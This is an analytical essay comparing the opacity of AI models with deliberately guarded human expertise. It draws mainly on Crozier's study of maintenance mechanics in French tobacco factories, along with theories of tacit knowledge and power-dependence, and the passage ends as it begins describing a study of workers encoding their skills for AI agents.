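# Opaque AI systems and deliberately guarded expertise compared

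## Guarded know-how, opacity and leverage

Organizations often depend on work they do not understand. A factory may rely on a mechanic who fixes its machines and will not say how he does it. A company may rely on a neural network whose makers can print every weight (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) but cannot say why it gave a particular answer. In both cases the work is opaque, meaning that the people who need it see the results but do not understand how they came about. The mechanic's opacity is secrecy, because he maintains it on purpose and could end it. The model's opacity results from training, not from anyone's decision to hide something.

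The sociologist Michel Crozier described maintenance workers in French state tobacco factories who gained power by keeping machine repair secret. AI is also something that many people need and few understand, but whether his finding applies to it depends on whether the workers' power came from other people's inability to understand the repairs or from their own ability to refuse to explain them.

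Researchers disagree about how opaque the models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a specific output, and that interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, still rests on major simplifying assumptions. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons in a language model are readable, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed. Even if Cammarata is right, reading individual neurons is not enough to explain a whole answer.

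### Knowing without being able to tell

The mechanic may not be able to explain the repair even if he wants to, because some of his knowledge may be tacit. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), who began *Tacit Knowing* from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. For example, a cyclist can keep his balance without knowing how he does it, or with a wrong idea of how.

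Polanyi explained this by saying that we can know a thing either by attending to it or by relying on it while we attend to something else. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on a pattern of small muscular acts. If he turns his whole attention to those acts, he can no longer ride properly, much as a batsman misses the ball when he looks at his bat. Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. People know a familiar face at a glance, but almost any description they can give of it would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but it is useless to them until they have practised at the bedside.

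Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. Instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by his own intelligent effort, and in closing it he discovers what the teacher could not say. Writing down the principle of a skill does not remove this difficulty. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work in this tradition, cites Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle: to correct an angle of imbalance α at speed v, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. The formula explains the performance, but no human rides by it, though a robot with faster reactions might. A list of a model's weights is nearly the opposite, because anyone with a suitable computer can use it to reproduce what the model does, but it explains almost nothing.

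The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divided the subject according to why the knowledge stays unspoken:

- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The holder could tell it and has not, perhaps because he is keeping a secret, perhaps because it never occurs to him that the other person needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Chicago Reference, in its description of Collins's 2010 book on the subject, gives balancing on a bicycle as the example. Collins thought that science could in principle spell this kind out.
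- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins could foresee no way of spelling it out. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable requires a share in the standards of the people who bake and eat bread.

A single craftsman normally has all three, and they feel alike to a learner because each can be learned only by spending time with someone who has it. This similarity can give the craftsman leverage. A factory manager who gets no explanation from his mechanic cannot easily tell whether the mechanic is unwilling or unable to give one, and a mechanic who likes being needed has good reason to pass off a simple trick as a matter of feel.

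A trained network fits none of Collins's kinds. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes a passage in which he groups neural nets with sieves and trees, as things for which "mechanism" is a better word than tacit knowledge. He wrote that in 2010, about far simpler networks, and some people would now contest it. For the question of power, it is enough that none of the people around the model has an explanation of its answers that they could give or withhold, whether or not machines know anything.

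### Tacit and guarded are different properties

Know-how is tacit if its holder has not put it into words, and guarded if he is keeping it from others. It can be one without being the other.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a case in which know-how was tacit and mostly unguarded. A team at Moscow State University had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, lose their vibration extraordinarily slowly. Physicists express this as a quality factor, and the team had measured values up to 400 million. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 none of them got above roughly 50 million. A Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, then worked with a Russian colleague in its own laboratory, and still failed. In June 1999, when the colleague returned for another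 week, the group passed 100 million.

Much of what the Glasgow experimenters had to learn was hard to write down. The crystal hangs in a loop of fine thread, which needs a trace of grease. The crystal wobbles if there is too much, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. Nobody had words for the right amount. The Russian visitor would grease a silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and one of the experimenters told Collins that he judged the grease by a "feel for what's enough". The Russians were not hiding this, since they had mentioned the fatty film in a book and came to Scotland to help. But they did let Western scientists go on thinking that the crystals might be special ones grown for military use. A few useful details, such as how far to pump down the vacuum on a trial run, could also have been explained in a letter.

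Obstetric forceps show the opposite combination. Peter Chamberlen invented them, and according to *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps* (Donaldson, 1912), he and his descendants used them for three or four generations before the secret got out. Donaldson described the instrument as crude and short, with a curve to fit the child's head. Using it certainly took skill, but the family's advantage lay in an object that anyone who got a good look at it could have copied, and they evidently had no trouble explaining it to each other.

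The distinction affects what a holder can bargain with. The Chamberlens could sell their secret. A person whose skill is wholly tacit has no explanation to sell, but he can still refuse to do the work or take an apprentice. He therefore has power even though he cannot put his skill into words, and explaining that power requires an account that does not start from secrecy.

### Power as the other side's dependence

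The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied one. He objected to the habit of calling people or groups powerful as though power were a trait, like height. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so a statement about power is empty until it specifies over whom. Emerson located power in the relation, and derived it from need:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

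In Emerson's theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power here means the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence rises with its stake in what A provides and falls as its alternatives improve, taking their drawbacks into account. Emerson left the exact form of this function to later measurement. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, and A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A.

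Emerson gives the everyday example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They need each other equally, and they take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B still needs A as much as before, but A now needs B less, so B has less power over A. Emerson expected A to start getting his way more often, even if none of the children understood what had changed.

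Emerson also listed what could restore the balance. B can lose interest in playing or find other friends. B can make the friendship matter more to A, for instance by giving him status. Or B and C can band together, so that A can no longer turn to one when the other refuses. The playground is a thought experiment, so it shows that power can shift without anybody planning it, but not how often this happens. The theory is limited to actors who are persons or groups, and Emerson defined A's dependence on B in terms of goals that "appropriate actions on B's part" would help A reach. A farmer depends on rain, but rain is not an actor in this sense, and he cannot offer it status or form a coalition against it.

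### Leverage, and risks without an owner

Emerson remarked that mutual dependence puts each party in a position to "grant or deny" what the other wants. From here on, "leverage" means the ability to obtain concessions because others depend on something one can grant or withhold.

The Chamberlens tried to use their secret as leverage at least twice. *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the published lectures of the physician Robert Gooch, includes an account of papers found in a hidden closet in the family's old house in Essex. Among them was a petition to the House of Commons in which the petitioner lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted at disclosing a safer method for a sum of money. The family had leverage because the stakes were high, the alternatives were poor, and it could choose whether to share the method. The other attempt shows that withholding a secret gives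 leverage only if the other side believes the secret is worth having. Hugh Chamberlen travelled to Paris in 1670 hoping to sell it and, as Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past*, tried to demonstrate its value by delivering a patient of the leading French obstetrician. He failed and fatally injured her, and soon left France.

Dependence can also cause harm when there is no other party to exploit it. The IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, repeats the international standard definition of a risk owner as the person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage the risk. That definition doesn't require knowledge, so a manager may be formally accountable for a danger she has no means of seeing. Here, a risk is unowned if no single party has the knowledge to notice it, the authority to act on it and a reason to do so, even if a risk register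 names an owner.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes how an organization can miss an ethical problem without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose an insurer's pricing software converts addresses into map locations, and this step lets the demographic make-up of neighbourhoods affect customers' risk scores. The data engineer knows the step exists but regards it as routine data preparation, so colleagues who would recognize a fairness problem never hear of it. Because nobody is withholding anything, Gogoll rejects the usual economic model, in which an informed agent takes advantage of an uninformed principal. His example is an illustration rather than a finding, though he draws on field studies of AI teams in which people knew about problems but had no workable way to act on them. In his account, the knowledge exists in the organization but is divided among its staff, whereas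 with an opaque model there may be nobody who holds even part of it.

### Who holds power when nobody controls the opacity?

Suppose B depends on something opaque, and nobody keeps it opaque on purpose or could end the opacity simply by choosing to. Does anyone hold power over B? There are three possible answers, and more than one might be true of the same organization, for different things it needs.

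- The system does. B's stake is high and B's alternatives are poor, so Emerson's formula seems to assign a great deal of power to whatever sits at the other end. Anyone who defends this answer has to show that a model can be a party to the relation, with something to demand and the ability to refuse, or else explain why power does not require that.
- Some other party does. Nobody can offer or refuse a full explanation of the model, but people do control things close to it, such as access, changes, or the job of telling everyone else what an output means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, which suggests that many users have few alternatives. It also notes that developers keep much of what they do know to themselves, so there is ordinary secrecy around the unchosen opacity. The difficulty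 for this answer is to show that the opacity itself adds to anyone's power, since a company that controls access to a useful product has leverage even when its customers understand the product perfectly.
- Nobody does. B is dependent and exposed, and no one can turn that into concessions. On this view the thing to look for is an unowned risk. The same report observes that responsibility for AI harms is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. That is compatible with nobody being in charge of a danger, but it does not establish it, because several parties may each hold enough knowledge and authority to act and simply prefer not to.

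## How maintenance workers in French tobacco factories kept repair secret

In French state tobacco factories, the mechanics who adjusted and repaired the machines had the most influence on the floor, but no official authority over anyone there. Crozier, in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of a book he published in French in 1963, traced their influence to breakdowns, the only important events that the factory's rules could not settle beforehand. Only the mechanics could deal with breakdowns, and they took care that nobody else learned how.

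### The factories and their rules

Crozier could not name the organization, so he called it the Industrial Monopoly and said only that it made a simple product in everyday use. It had thirty factories and about 10,000 workers. Another branch of the state sold the product, revenue depended mainly on tax decisions, and production costs were small by comparison, so nobody pressed the factories hard to become more efficient. Crozier regarded this as a kind of natural experiment, because with so little outside pressure he could watch how the groups inside an organization dealt with each other.

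Rules fixed nearly everything the factories did. Head office set pay and production quotas for the whole country after bargaining with the unions. The law reserved four-fifths of production jobs for people such as war widows and disabled veterans, and anyone who got one had complete job security. When a post opened, the longest-serving volunteer got it, and if nobody volunteered, the newest worker had to move. A factory director could not hire or dismiss anyone. The foremen under him mostly took attendance, moved people between posts as the seniority rules required, and kept count of materials and output.

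A production shop had between 60 and 130 production workers, most of them women, and about a dozen mechanics. Each mechanic normally had sole charge of three machines, although in one plant he had six for more delicate work. The mechanics answered to the factory's technical engineer, so the foreman ran the shop without authority over the men who maintained its machines.

The machines stopped often, partly because the raw material varied. Detailed rules covered what should happen after a breakdown, but they could not determine when one would happen or how long the repair would take. A short stoppage was only a nuisance. After an hour and a half, the workers at the machine had to work harder to make up the lost output. If the repair took longer still, they might have to do unpopular odd jobs for less pay, or they might be reassigned by seniority, which split up teams and set off quarrels about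 rank. A production worker who wanted to avoid these consequences needed her mechanic's goodwill. Crozier knew of factories in France and abroad that coped much better with similar problems, so uneven material did not fully explain the stoppages.

### The interviews, and a gap in them

His team spent a month on a pilot study in a factory outside the Paris region. It then studied three plants in and around Paris closely, and about two-thirds of the thirty factories more lightly. In the three plants it interviewed half the mechanics and 129 production workers, or one in six. It also interviewed the managers and the foremen who were at work, usually about ten foremen of two grades in each plant.

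Crozier's team had expected the foremen to matter most and designed the survey to compare one foreman's shop with another's, but those comparisons found very little. Crozier realized too late that he should have compared the small groups of workers around each mechanic. Because his team had sampled production workers and mechanics independently, he could not match a production worker's answers with those of the mechanic she depended on. His figures show how the two groups regarded each other, but not whether, for example, secretive mechanics got more deference from their production workers than open ones did.

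Crozier nearly got no answers from the mechanics. The researchers already knew them through the unions, where mechanics were often the real leaders, so they spent two preparatory weeks at the first plant mostly with the production workers. The mechanics felt passed over and boycotted the survey until the interviews at the second plant had gone well. There, the researchers had first held a meeting to explain their plans to all the mechanics. None objected, and Crozier thought this was because the researchers had shown respect for the real hierarchy of the shop.

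### How the mechanics guarded repair

The mechanics never explained a fault or a repair to the production workers who stood at the machines all day. They also forbade each worker to adjust her own machine, and Crozier called such an adjustment the only unforgivable offence she could commit against them. The ban removed the most obvious way to learn, since an operator who can make small adjustments and see what happens will learn a lot without any explanation.

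Over time, the maintenance workers also made the plans and maintenance instructions disappear from the shops. The researchers looked for written instructions on adjusting, maintaining or repairing the machines and found none in any of the three plants, although head office had notes and manuals on these subjects. This is the best evidence in the study that the know-how was guarded and not simply hard to express, because someone had written down at least part of it, but the documents were missing from the shops where people needed them.

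A manual from head office would have been of limited help, however, because the mechanics had also based all maintenance on adjusting each machine individually, and only they knew the settings. A foreman could have learned from a manual how a type of machine worked, but not how the mechanics had adjusted a particular one.

New mechanics learned the settings and other tricks of the trade slowly, from their colleagues. Although they were already skilled and had passed a difficult competitive examination, they depended on the older mechanics for years. The system was hard on them, especially those who had worked in industry elsewhere, and for some years they were less enthusiastic about the trade than the older men. Crozier thought the group accepted these drawbacks because the whole arrangement depended on them.

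The foremen were the only people left whom management could have used to look into maintenance, and the mechanics steadily attacked their competence. One competent foreman, who was plainly right, could not get his unfavourable opinion of a mechanic passed on. In the interviews, 46% of the mechanics expressed specific doubts about the foremen's competence. A third of the foremen expressed doubts about the mechanics' competence, and another 29% declined to answer. When asked whether the mechanics interfered with their authority over production workers, only 17% of the foremen said yes, but more than a third would not answer. There were only about thirty foremen, so each of their percentages represents a small number of people, but their refusals to answer may still be more informative than their answers.

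The technical engineer, who ranked above the mechanics, might have ended the secrecy, but he had his own reasons not to. Everybody had to call on him for repairs large and small, and he wanted his job to stay loosely defined. He backed the mechanics, and they respected and even idealized him.

The mechanics also kept each other in line. Crozier discussed his results with seven of them, most of whom had been lukewarm about their trade when interviewers saw them alone. As a group they gave the official, enthusiastic view, even though he had just shown them their own earlier answers and they did not dispute the figures. This group discipline is a reason for caution about any survey answer on which the mechanics were nearly unanimous.

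It is hard to judge how much of the skill was tacit as well as guarded. Crozier wrote that the work relied on rules of thumb, and he did not test how long an outsider would have taken to learn them. But the mechanics would have had little reason to forbid operators from making adjustments if no operator could have learned to make them.

### What the other workers thought of them

The interviewers asked workers in the production shops whether the mechanics repaired a broken machine as fast as they could. A third said yes, 55% said it depended on the mechanic, and 12% said no. Three-quarters still said they got on well with their own mechanic. Their resentment showed in their answers about mechanics in general. 45% thought mechanics had too little work, and 59% thought the difference in pay was too large. One woman said, "We depend on them," and added that the mechanics were in command.

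Machine operators, who depended most directly on the mechanics and dealt with them constantly, criticized them least. The women who took the finished product off the machine and the labourers who fed some of the machines never dealt with the mechanics. In two of the plants, 45% of operators said that the mechanics did what they could and only 5% said that they did not, compared with 25% and 25% among the other workers. Crozier thought the operators were holding back, because they also complained more than the others about their workload and the technical service as a whole. In his view, they had moved their resentment to subjects that were safe to discuss. That fits the answers, though the simplest explanation would be that operators saw more of the mechanics' work and judged it more fairly. Only 58 people were interviewed, so a few different answers would change the pattern.

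He considered whether this was a conflict between men and women. The labourers were men but answered much like the women in the same position, so he concluded that sex played some part but dependence mattered more.

Attitudes to mechanization divided the groups more sharply:

| Group | Hostile | Moderately favourable | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| Mechanics | 20% | 57% | 23% |
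| Foremen | 17% | 40% | 43% |

"Moderately favourable" means that a person thought machines improved the organization of work but did not make it easier for the worker. The mechanics' views on machines were much closer to those of the foremen, whom they despised, than to those of the production workers, their union allies. The mechanics' secrecy therefore doesn't seem to be part of a general dislike of new machinery.

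The production workers seem to have learned their hostility to mechanization in the factory. Of the twelve people in the sample with less than two years' service, two-thirds favoured mechanization, compared with 30% of those who had been there longer. That is a very small group, but Crozier found that newcomers also came to share the majority's view of the seniority rules. He suggested that production workers saw mechanization as the one change that could still happen to them, and feared that management would use it to reopen a settlement that suited them.

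### What the mechanics gained, and what held them back

The mechanics gained a freedom from supervision that was unusual for manual workers, and considerable influence over other people's work. Almost half of them said they often gave advice to "their" operators, and 69% said the operators listened. Two-thirds liked their trade very much, and none spoke badly of it.

But the mechanics had little leverage outside the shop. Head office set pay scales nationally. The mechanics wanted the chance to become assistant engineers, which the Monopoly's system of separate careers ruled out. Management would have liked to offer them foremen's posts, but the mechanics had no interest in joining the group they had spent years humiliating. More than four in ten said they would prefer a system with better chances of promotion, even if it meant giving up some security.

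The production workers put up with the mechanics because the alliance between the two groups had secured the seniority rules and good conditions, and it depended on the mechanics in a strike. Crozier judged that a strike was sure to succeed if the mechanics joined and very unlikely to succeed if they didn't. From time to time a few mechanics set up a separate union, which seldom lasted but reminded the production workers of what they stood to lose. The production workers could have sided with the foremen and management instead, and some talked about it, but that would have put them back under the ordinary authority of a boss. In Emerson's terms, they had only a poor alternative to the alliance.

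The alliance restrained the mechanics too. They had to work beside the same people for the rest of their careers, and they felt the hostility around them. The operators stayed friendly while the other workers grumbled freely, and Crozier thought this combination worked rather well as a check. The mechanics demanded much less than they could have. They might favour one operator over another, but they looked after the machines carefully and always did a competent repair when called. They also had to respect the common idea of a fair day's work. They resisted for a long time, but head office eventually made them accept three machines each instead of two, because everybody knew that two did not keep them busy.

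The mechanics' power was also unofficial, which made it awkward to defend. Unlike a foreman, who could point to his title when his authority was attacked, they could not openly claim a right to be obeyed. Crozier thought this explained much of their aggressiveness. Their attacks on the other groups discouraged individual mechanics from making private deals and headed off questions about the mechanics' position.

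### Why a rare uncertainty is worth more

Crozier wanted the case to support a general account of power in organizations. He started with the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. He then argued that this power depends on how well A can predict what B will do and how uncertain B is about what A will do. The seniority rules and quotas made a production worker's conduct easy to predict, but no rule did the same for the mechanic who decided what was wrong with her machine and how soon he could get to it.

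Crozier directed this argument against the early theorists of scientific management, who hoped to find the single best way to do every job. If they had succeeded, everyone's behaviour would be predictable, and no one would have anything to bargain with. Since some uncertainty always remains, he concluded that rules can move power from one group to another but cannot abolish it.

In his account, control of a source of uncertainty therefore gives a group more power when such sources are rarer. An ordinary company faces many, such as its customers, its finances and its technology. Different groups handle them, so each has something to bargain with, and managers can settle competing claims and play groups off against each other. Managers also handle the largest uncertainty, whether the company will survive. In the Monopoly, survival was not in doubt, and rules had removed nearly every other uncertainty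 from the shop floor. The mechanics controlled the only one left, so no one else had comparable bargaining power.

Crozier added that an uncertainty counts only if people recognize that it affects them. Nobody can gain influence from being able to deal with a problem that nobody can detect or admits exists. Machine stoppages met this condition because production workers could easily tell when a machine had stopped.

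His own comparisons suggest that rarity may not be quite the right variable. He discussed a gypsum mine, studied by the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, in which the miners had a similarly strong and stable position. They faced the physical danger, set their own workload and decided how much the mine produced, so they controlled practically all of the important uncertainties, not just one. In both the mine and the tobacco factory, a single group controlled whatever uncertainty there was. Rarity would then matter mainly because one source of uncertainty is easier to monopolize than several. This refines his claim, and strategic contingencies theory later treated the question more systematically.

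The account also explains why the mechanics cared so much about documents. Crozier argued that experts undermine their own position by succeeding. When a problem is new, only the expert can handle it. Once he has turned his solution into instructions, other people can follow them and no longer need him. A mechanic who left a good repair manual where others could read it would have given up the advantage his expertise gave him.

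### How this power produces more rules

Crozier went on to argue that power of this kind feeds the rules that created it. His vicious circle runs as follows:

1. Workers want protection from arbitrary bosses, so they press for impersonal rules, and for head office to make the decisions.
2. The rules take discretion away from the bosses, but they cannot cover everything.
3. Whoever controls what is left over gains power over the people it affects.
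4. Those people feel dependent and frustrated, and press for still more rules and centralization.

The new rules do not address the cause of the problem, because rules cannot determine when machines break down. They may even make the problem worse by restricting the foremen and directors who might otherwise have improved maintenance.

He had good evidence for the beginning of the circle. The workers had fought for ten years to win the decrees that made seniority decisive, and those decrees took away the foremen's power to hand out good and bad jobs as they liked. The evidence for the later steps is thinner. Production workers who complained more about stoppages also tended to complain more about how management applied the seniority rules, as one would expect if they blamed the authorities for trouble that the mechanics could have eased. But this correlation comes from a single round of interviews,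 and the two complaints may have had the same cause, because stoppages set off reshuffles under the seniority rules. Nothing in the survey shows that resentment of the mechanics ever produced a new rule.

Crozier criticized an earlier theory of bureaucracy, by the sociologist Robert Merton, for not explaining why an organization doesn't keep getting worse if rigid rules create problems that call for still more rules. Crozier's own answer for the Monopoly was that it had settled into an almost stationary balance, in which each group defended its position and none expected to win. That is plausible, but it means the circle explains why the system stayed as it was and does not predict an endless growth of rules.

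### How far three plants can carry the argument

The three plants are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be, because they had the same rules, unions and head office, and much the same machines. Still, the same behaviour appeared in all three, so it was not an accident of one factory or one difficult group of men. The lighter survey of the other factories extends this a little, since Crozier found that they differed from the Paris plants less than people had supposed. The Paris plants did apply the rules more strictly, allow fewer local arrangements, and have more tension and less cooperation, so they show the pattern at its clearest and probably at its strongest.

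Testing the claim about rare uncertainties would require comparing organizations that face different numbers of them. For this comparison, Crozier relied on other people's studies and his own earlier work at a Paris accounting agency. The main uncertainty there was how much work the public would bring in, which no group of employees controlled. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the English text of a later chapter, describes the agency as free of the usual personal dependence but reliant on a rigid and authoritarian hierarchy. The contrast supports Crozier's claim, although he chose his comparisons after forming the theory.

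The Monopoly was also unusual in having no competitors and no movement between groups of staff, and both helped the mechanics. Crozier imagined a private firm with open promotion, where an ambitious technical engineer would use his strategic position to try for the director's job. He could get it only by showing that he could organize maintenance rationally, which would destroy his own group's power.

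French culture may partly explain the pattern. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, the English edition of the same book, Crozier argued that one cannot understand a bureaucracy apart from the culture around it. *Michel Crozier's Long March*, an article on how the book came about, identifies his main cultural finding as a fear of face-to-face communication, which led people to prefer impersonal go-betweens. Workers less afraid of confrontation might have quarrelled openly with the mechanics. In *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, Bourrier (1996) applied strategic analysis, the method Crozier had proposed, to two plants that also depend heavily on maintenance, and found that they organized it quite differently. So the importance of maintenance does not by itself determine how people will organize it.

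Crozier may also have been too quick to see strategy. According to an essay in La Vie des idées, he believed that people will always rework a formal organization and try to turn it to their advantage. Someone who believes this will tend to see a missing manual as a deliberate tactic, when it might have gone missing because skilled men had no use for it. The ban on adjustments and the attacks on foremen make the strategic reading more convincing here, but he reported these as general practice and gave few particular incidents.

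Crozier also had no way to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the mechanics' other advantages. If management had put the manuals back in the shops, the mechanics would still have been the only people assigned to repair the machines, and the unions would still have needed them in a strike. They would probably have lost some leverage, but his study cannot show how much.

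## What workers need in order to keep know-how to themselves

Many people know things about their work that their employers do not. When Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, surveyed 1,039 US employees, more than 80% said that they had expertise in areas such as client relations and project management that their employer had not recorded. Few of them can have had anything like the power of Crozier's mechanics. His account of the tobacco factories suggests that a group needs four things before it can guard its know-how successfully:

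- Outsiders cannot pick the know-how up by watching.
- The holders act together, because one person who explains everything makes the others' silence worthless.
- Newcomers learn the work from the group. If they could learn it from a school or a manual, the employer could hire people who owed the group nothing.
- The employer has no quick substitute, such as a contractor or a different machine.

The mechanics had all four, so their case cannot show what happens when one is missing. Other workplaces give some idea, although they differ from the tobacco factories in many other ways.

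### When the employer writes the work down

The two American nuclear plants that Bourrier studied in 1992 and 1993 required maintenance workers to follow written procedures exactly. No set of procedures is complete, so workers regularly reached steps that did not fit the job. How they responded determined who gained from their know-how.

At a French nuclear plant that Bourrier had studied earlier, workers filled gaps in the procedures as they went along and could keep what they noticed to themselves. Filling the gaps showed that they were competent and let them keep some autonomy and power. At the first American plant, a worker who found a bad step had to tell his foreman, who needed an engineer to change the text. The plant had as many of these engineers as foremen, and during shutdowns they worked in the foremen's offices, so the change usually came quickly. At the second plant, the foreman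 wrote the change with his crew, and a committee of senior managers reviewed it, normally the next morning. At both American plants, what a worker noticed could therefore end up in a document that other crews would use.

Workers at both American plants followed the rules, although Crozier's theory had led Bourrier to expect that they would bend them to their own advantage. They also had less reason to hold anything back. Those at the first plant got constant help, and their union discouraged them from taking initiative outside their jobs. Those at the second had an official say in how to do the work, so they did not need an unofficial one. Each week, a technician from the second plant's crews volunteered as a quality inspector and reported to the head of quality control instead of his foreman. The men told Bourrier that nobody could hide bad work from one of their own. A manager who doubts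 a mechanic's explanation can judge it much better if another mechanic is checking the job for him.

Bourrier was studying how the plants stayed reliable, so she may have missed know-how that the crews kept quiet about. The first plant's approach was also expensive. Its planning centre employed almost a hundred people and spent eighteen months preparing for each shutdown.

According to Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)*, French manufacturers had been trying to put maintenance on paper since the end of the Second World War. In the 1950s, maintenance engineers drew up inspection sheets that listed every point to check on a machine. They preferred too much detail to too little, so that someone else could do the job if the regular man was away. They also combined the sheet with the inspector's book of repair vouchers,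 so he had to carry the sheet with him and could not work from memory. For repairs, they introduced planners, who chose the methods and materials and estimated the time. The planner issued a numbered slip for each job, and a worker who did a job without one risked not getting paid for it.

When sceptics objected that no two breakdowns were alike, the planners' supporters answered with figures from their workshops. In a mechanical workshop, 25 kinds of job took up 8,026 of 19,200 hours, or 42%. In a carpentry workshop, 26 kinds took up 27% of the hours. That may have been enough to make planning worthwhile, but more than half of the hours in both workshops went to less common jobs, where the repairer's judgement probably still mattered a lot. In the 1960s the engineers also wrote step-by-step manuals for diagnosing breakdowns and hired subcontractors, partly to expose their own maintenance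 departments to competition.

These methods threatened almost everything that a group relies on to guard its know-how. How well they worked is less clear, because Chatzis drew on engineers' journals and conferences, which show what engineers recommended rather than what workers let them do. Secrecy was also not the engineers' main concern. At meetings in 1949 and 1950, they worried that a skilled repairman often earned no more than an unskilled production worker with a bonus, which suggests that repair skills alone gave a worker little bargaining power over pay.

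By the late 1970s, separating maintenance from production had become a problem, because repairers who spent little time near the machines were slow to work out what was wrong with them. Several firms responded by combining the two jobs, and from the 1980s some production workers also did maintenance, which the tobacco mechanics had forbidden.

### An expert whom nobody asked

A worker can have rare and valuable know-how and still get nothing for it. *Repair in Socio-technical Systems* (Colmellere, 2015) describes a French pharmaceutical plant whose largest workshop stopped for three weeks in April 2004 because an unreliable nozzle would no longer hold a vacuum. Three engineers tested each of its parts and searched a log of past modifications, which was incomplete. When they ran out of ideas, they asked one of the workshop's two maintenance technicians, who had been at the plant for almost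 forty years. He found that his colleague had altered the machine slightly to improve its performance, and the repair took a few hours.

The delay arose because the engineers were reluctant to ask, not because the technician refused. Before the breakdown, managers had assumed the nozzle would work and had little idea how much this depended on him. Crozier had argued that an uncertainty gives nobody influence until others recognize it. Even after three weeks of lost production, the plant did not hire more technicians for the workshop or change the terms on which it used subcontractors, though it did add a maintenance engineer to the workshop's management.

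Two technicians also have little power as a group. Contractors had been taking over routine repairs at the plant since 1990, and Colmellere reports the same shift across industry since the 1980s. The technicians who remained were fewer, less united and further from the machines, so they lost influence. Yet knowledge of each machine's quirks became more critical and harder to acquire. Workers can therefore lose leverage even as their employer depends more on what they know, if the employer notices only that it can buy routine repairs elsewhere.

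### Photocopier technicians who shared freely

The photocopier technicians Julian Orr described in the 1990s were a close community who taught each other by telling "war stories" about difficult repairs. According to Colmellere's summary of Orr's work, even the experts could not put all of their skill into words. Stories were useful partly because a colleague who heard about a strange fault could learn to recognize the next one, even if the teller could not state a general rule.

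Unlike the tobacco mechanics, Orr's technicians also helped customers make sense of their machines. In *Stewards of the Organization*, Reiss-Sorokin (2023) cites Orr for the point that repairers can give customers the vocabulary and context they need.

The technicians had little to gain from withholding know-how from customers. They earned recognition by solving difficult problems and getting on well with customers. If they could not fix a copier, the company could replace it, whereas a production worker in a tobacco factory had to wait for her mechanic. So a group can have tacit skills, strong loyalties and its own way of training people without guarding its know-how from the people it serves.

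Reiss-Sorokin's own study, of repair teams at an American university, shows how much an employer can record without learning how to do the work. The university replaced paper forms with a computerized system in 2003, and managers began comparing teams by how many work orders each team closed per week. In one case, a mechanic noticed water under an electrical unit and the supervisor sent a plumber. The plumber reported that he had fixed the problem, then added that the drainage there was always a little slow. A count of closed orders would not include that remark. His supervisor heard it and could understand it because the university's supervisors were trained repair workers.

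### Hiding knowledge from colleagues

Outside maintenance, researchers have mostly studied how individual employees withhold knowledge from each other. Connelly and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, defined knowledge hiding as an intentional attempt to withhold or conceal knowledge that another person has requested. They measured it by asking people how they had responded to a colleague's request. Some had pretended not to know, some had promised help they did not mean to give, and others had explained that they were not allowed to tell. Someone who never thinks to mention a useful fact is not hiding it in this sense. The definition also leaves out some of what the tobacco mechanics did, because a person can get rid of a manual that nobody has asked for.

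*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), a proposal for software that would let employees' AI assistants exchange know-how, cites a finding by Connelly and colleagues that hiding knowledge at work was widespread. It adds that other researchers have traced this hiding to competition, abusive treatment and the feeling that one owns what one knows. But Sundaresan argues that people usually fail to share what they know because they are busy, nobody prompts them, or they have no idea who could use it.

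Workers who hide knowledge individually can also hurt themselves. *What Goes Around Comes Around* (Černe et al., 2014) found that employees who hid knowledge tended to be less creative, and explained this by their colleagues becoming distrustful and holding back in return. The tobacco mechanics largely avoided this problem because they hid their know-how from other groups but shared it with the people they needed to learn from. This may be the greatest advantage of guarding know-how as a group.

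### Asking workers to teach an AI system

Employers have recently begun asking staff to turn their expertise into "skills", reusable packages of instructions and examples for AI agents. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond. They recruited 61 American-style office professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, and gave each a realistic task, such as negotiating a discount with a customer. Participants wrote what they would do and why, and answered questions from simulated coworkers. An AI model then extracted the reusable knowledge, and the participants checked it.

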